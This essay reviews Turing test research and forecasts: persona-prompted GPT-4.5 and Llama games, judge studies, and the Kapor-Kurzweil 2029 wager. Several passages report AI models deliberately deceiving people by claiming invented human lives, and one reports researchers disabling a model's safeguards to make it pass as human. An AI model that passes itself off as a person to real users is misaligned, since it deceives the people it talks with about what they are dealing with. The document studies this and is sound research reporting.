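Llama's 56% is close to the 50% that a perfect impersonator would get. GPT-4.5's 73% is odder, because its judges were right in only 27% of games and would have done better by tossing a coin. They must have noticed some difference between the two players and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One judge, who was 87% confident, chose GPT-4.5 for its "human vibes" (Popular AI, 2026, *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*).

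The judges' reasons help explain this. Judges tended to choose the player who made small typing errors, didn't know things and answered directly without sounding formal. The persona prompt produced a character much like that, while a real person who wrote carefully could lose. The 73% therefore depends partly on what people in 2025 expected a chatbot to sound like, and the rate could fall in later tests as people learn that chatbots can be sloppy too.

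ELIZA's score is a good argument against the 30% pass mark, because a 1966 program with no understanding came within seven points of it. GPT-4.5 and Llama both cleared 30% without a persona, and in Jones and Bergen's two-player games of 2024, judges had already taken GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. A machine first did as well as real people in the 2025 games, so 2025 is the fairest date for when a machine passed the short test.

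### Time, judges and the persona

Five minutes is very little time for a judge to divide between two conversations, so Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people from Prolific for the fifteen-minute games. Llama's score stayed at 56%, while ELIZA's fell from 23% to 17%. The fall could be chance, but it makes sense because ELIZA soon starts repeating itself, which a modern language model doesn't have to do.

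Critics also point out that the judges had no training. Jones and Bergen tested students and Prolific users, and the students did slightly better. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that students could ask each other about shared things such as the campus. But neither group was practised at exposing machines. Dolan lists computer science experts and people trained to recognise machine-written text among the judges researchers might test next.

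A much larger study gives some idea of how they would do. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), Mengmi Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues reported 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. Most of these tests were quite unlike Turing's, because the judge looked at a finished piece of work, such as a picture caption or a list of word associations, and said whether it came from a person or a machine.

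One of the six tasks was conversation. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the study's 2025 manuscript, reports on 510 conversations between two people, two machines or one of each, usually with 12 messages from each side. Judges who read them correctly identified human speakers 66% of the time and mistook machines for people 53% of the time. The second figure is almost exactly what Clark and colleagues had found with GPT-2's short passages. The newer study mixed old and new models, so the similarity doesn't mean that machines hadn't improved. It does suggest that reading a text is a weak way to tell whether a person or a machine wrote it.

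Judges did far better when they could ask questions. Zhang and colleagues also built a mobile app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, for up to 20 exchanges. The judges identified the machine every time, even when the researchers asked the human players to imitate a machine. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question and explained that it was an artificial intelligence program. Its answers also showed too much knowledge of chemistry and physics, and tended to be unconvincing on personal matters such as family.

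Some of those giveaways came from the way OpenAI had trained the model to behave, so the researchers tried again with a version of Llama 3 that had its safeguards disabled. In 188 new trials with 28 people, the judges were no longer always right. They improved as the conversation went on, but Jones and Bergen's judges apparently didn't. The two experiments used different models and prompts, and 28 people is a small group. It is still unclear whether more time helps judges against a good language model, which matters a great deal for the long adversarial test.

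Expertise helped a little. When 33 AI experts took the reading tests, they recognised machine answers more often than other people did, but were no better at recognising human ones. Ordinary judges improved slightly when they were told after each practice trial whether they had been right, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The Jones and Bergen result would therefore probably hold with somewhat better judges, but no experiment has tested modern models against a panel of people who detect machines as a job or hobby.

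The most serious complication is the persona prompt, which raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 percentage points. The difference between GPT-4.5 and Llama was only 17 points when both had a persona. Bergen accepts that the models needed help. He thinks they can seem human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

The human-written persona limits what the result shows about the models' own insight, but it is a poor reason to deny that a machine passed. Turing allowed the machine any trick, and somebody has to write the program anyway. Weizenbaum wrote all of ELIZA's rules by hand, whereas Jones and Bergen only had to describe a character. The persona also gave the models an excuse for short answers and ignorance, much as Eugene Goostman's supposed age and poor English did for that program. But Goostman fooled only a third of its judges, while judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often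 than the real people it was up against.

### Machines as judges, and faces on screen

Software may be able to spot a machine when people can't. In the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, a simple statistical classifier labelled machine sentences correctly 67% of the time and human ones 65% of the time. It worked from single sentences, while the human judges saw the whole conversation. However, it was trained on many labelled examples, and it did worse on machines whose writing was not in its training data.

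Chatbots without such training were very poor judges. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) describes a study at Université Paris Cité in which seven language models, roughly the versions available in mid-2025, each put up to ten questions to a hidden partner. The judges recognised a machine in 3 of 49 tests when it had only minimal instructions to act human, and never when it had a detailed persona. They correctly identified real people in 123 of 140 tests (88%), but this shows little skill, because they called almost every partner human.

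Tests of whether machines can pass as human have also moved beyond text. In October 2026 the company Tavus introduced Griffin, a model that talks to people over live video. In Tavus's trial, 48% of the people who talked to Griffin believed they were talking to a real person, compared with 2% for the previous best system, according to the Bulgarian report *Половината хора решиха, че говорят с човек*.

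### The long test and the wager

No published trial comes close to the conditions that Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on in 2002, which require judges to spend two hours with each candidate. In a fifteen-minute game with two partners, a judge averages seven and a half minutes with each, one sixteenth as long.

The wager is still open. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) runs until 2029, and the $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kurzweil or a committee member may call for an earlier session, but Kurzweil's published rules require whoever does so to find the money for it. The Long Now Foundation doesn't have to run more than two sessions before the last one. Neither man has much reason to pay for an early session when the final one in 2029 is free, so the lack of a pass is weak evidence about what machines could do.

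Kurzweil doesn't appear to think he has already won. *How hard should the Turing test be?* records that in 2014 he expected a long period of dubious claims that a computer had passed. In May 2026 he still predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029, though he thought that date might be conservative, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*.

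One person who bets on these questions argued in the comments on *AGI When?*, a page about a high-quality Turing test, that Kurzweil should lose his bet with Kapor on a technicality, because no company will train a machine to lie as thoroughly as the rules demand. The same commenter thought Kapor might concede anyway if he decided that machines were intelligent enough to pass and failed only because they hadn't been trained to lie that well.

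Honesty probably isn't much of an obstacle. Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it. In his experiments, a persona prompt was enough to make commercial models claim an invented human life for 15 minutes. Anyone entering a machine in 2029 could also use an open model and disable its safeguards, as Zhang and colleagues did. It looks harder to keep the invented life consistent for two hours while a judge takes notes.

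In October 2025 the Metaculus community gave about a one in four chance that a machine would pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test by 9 November 2026. No one had announced a pass by that date. Since the forecasters thought a pass was unlikely, this is only weak evidence against their judgment.

### Scoring the forecasts

The table uses 2025 as the year a machine passed the short test. If Goostman's 33% in 2014 counts as a pass, that date moves eleven years earlier and Turing's error shrinks to fourteen years.

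| Forecast | Version of the test | Date given | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Short test | About 2000 | 25 years too early |
| Turing, 1952 | No questions barred | 2052 or later | Open |
| Loebner Prize organisers, 1991 | Not specified | 2001 to 2011 | 14 to 24 years too early for the short test |
| Gray, 1999 | 30% pass mark | Between 2009 and 2049 | Right |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Tests that aren't rigorous | "Prevalent reports" of passes by 2019 | Partly right |
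| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2002 | Routine passes, then the wager's long test | 2029 | Open; the short test came 4 years sooner |
| Kapor, 2002 | Long adversarial test | Not by the end of 2029 | Open |
| 21 people at an AGI conference, 2009 | Not specified, probably hard | 2040 | 15 years too late for the short test; open for a long one |
| 81% of Americans polled by Pew, 2010 | Ordinary conversation | By 2050 | Right |
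| Commentary in The Conversation, 2014 | Not specified | No earlier than 2029 | At least 4 years too late for the short test |
| Domain experts in the 2022 tournament | Long test plus three other tasks | 2046 | Open |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Long test plus three other tasks | 2060 | Open |

Gray and the American public were right partly because their forecasts allowed a wide range of dates. Kurzweil took a bigger risk by naming a single year, 2029. That would have been closer than any other single year in the table if he had meant the short test, but he meant a harder one, which machines still have three years to pass.

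Counting errors in years is a little unfair to people who gave probabilities. The median respondent at the AGI conference saw a 10% chance of a pass by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between those points gives a chance of about 20% by 2025, so a pass in that year is a mild surprise. It would be no surprise if the respondents were thinking of a test that no machine has passed yet.

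The tournament forecasts could turn out much worse. The superforecasters' 90% range for a machine that could do all four tasks began in 2035. If Kurzweil wins his bet in 2029 with a machine that can also do the other three tasks, it will have arrived six years before their range began.

### Why the dates were wrong

Turing was right about the hardware that would exist by 2000 but badly underestimated how much of it a program would need to pass the test. If each of Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters takes two bytes, the model fills 810 gigabytes, about 6,500 times the 125 megabytes he allowed. His 125 megabytes was already a jump of roughly that size from the Manchester computer's storage. Nobody has established how small a program could pass, and one smaller than Llama may well be able to. But even GPT-2, which couldn't reliably keep up a conversation, learned from 40 gigabytes of text, 320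 times what Turing's machine could have stored.

Turing was also wrong about the labour involved. Handwritten programs, from ELIZA to Goostman, never got good at open conversation. The method that worked was much closer to his alternative of teaching a simple learner, though a language model must be trained on far more words than any child hears.

Later forecasters who extrapolated from hardware made a similar error. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 was confident that exponential growth would lead to computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010. Kurzweil did better because he allowed about nine years after 2020 for the software, and machines passed the short test after about five. However, his calculations assumed a $1,000 personal computer, and an 810-gigabyte model needs a much more expensive machine.

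Many of those who gave late dates seem to have made a different mistake, assuming that a machine would have to become as intelligent as a person before it could talk like one. Several respondents in the 2009 survey had pictured a machine with a superior mind pretending to be human. Kapor, in *Why I Think I Will Win*, required a machine to communicate at least as competently as a person, and Kurzweil thought it would have to be more intelligent than one. They disagreed about whether a machine would pass the test, but both thought that imitating a person was at least as hard as matching human intelligence.

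That was wrong for the short test. A language model has already learned human quirks from its training text. It mostly needs to stop behaving like a polished assistant, and the persona prompt achieved that. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He says the traits that persuaded the judges weren't the mathematical and logical kind of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind.

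The *Nature Human Behaviour* study supports him. Zhang and colleagues found almost no connection between how well a system imitated people and how well it scored on standard performance measures. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, fooled readers slightly more often than GPT-3.5 did. In picture captioning, a large modern model could describe an image accurately but miss what people found striking about it.

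The early forecasters may still be right about what the long test requires. In two hours of hostile questioning, a judge can ask about physics and childhood memories, ask the candidate to explain a joke, and return to something it said ninety minutes earlier. A machine that passed would need many of the abilities those forecasters had in mind, and might also have to hide some abilities that people lack.

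The evidence also doesn't show that AI researchers as a group predicted a pass too late. The one survey that asked them about the Turing test was tiny. The dates that Grace and colleagues' larger sample gave in 2016 for everyday language tasks were mostly between 2023 and 2026, close to the pass in 2025. Gray's prediction that a pass would need radically new ideas is harder to judge, because it is subjective whether the transformer was such an idea or another step in a long series.

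### A test that researchers had stopped trying to pass

By the time a machine passed the Turing test, hardly anyone was building one for that purpose. Biever (2023) reports in *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* that the Loebner contests stopped after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out. By then, Zhang and colleagues write, many researchers had moved on from arguing about whether the test measured intelligence and were comparing programs by their average scores on standard tasks. According to Fortune (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told readers in June 2023 that the test was outdated and that the field needed a new goal. Jones and Bergen released their results almost two years later.

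The machines that passed the Turing test were general-purpose models that their developers had made for other work. Two cognitive scientists gave the models a character to play and recruited students and paid volunteers as participants. Most forecasters had pictured something different. Loebner had a gold medal ready, and Kurzweil and Kapor had planned a committee and a schedule of interviews.

This makes 2025 a slightly misleading date, because it reflects when somebody ran a careful three-player test with a good persona prompt and a recent model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, might have passed the same test that year with a better prompt. Turing's error could therefore be a year or two smaller than the table shows, and the AGI conference's error a year or two larger.
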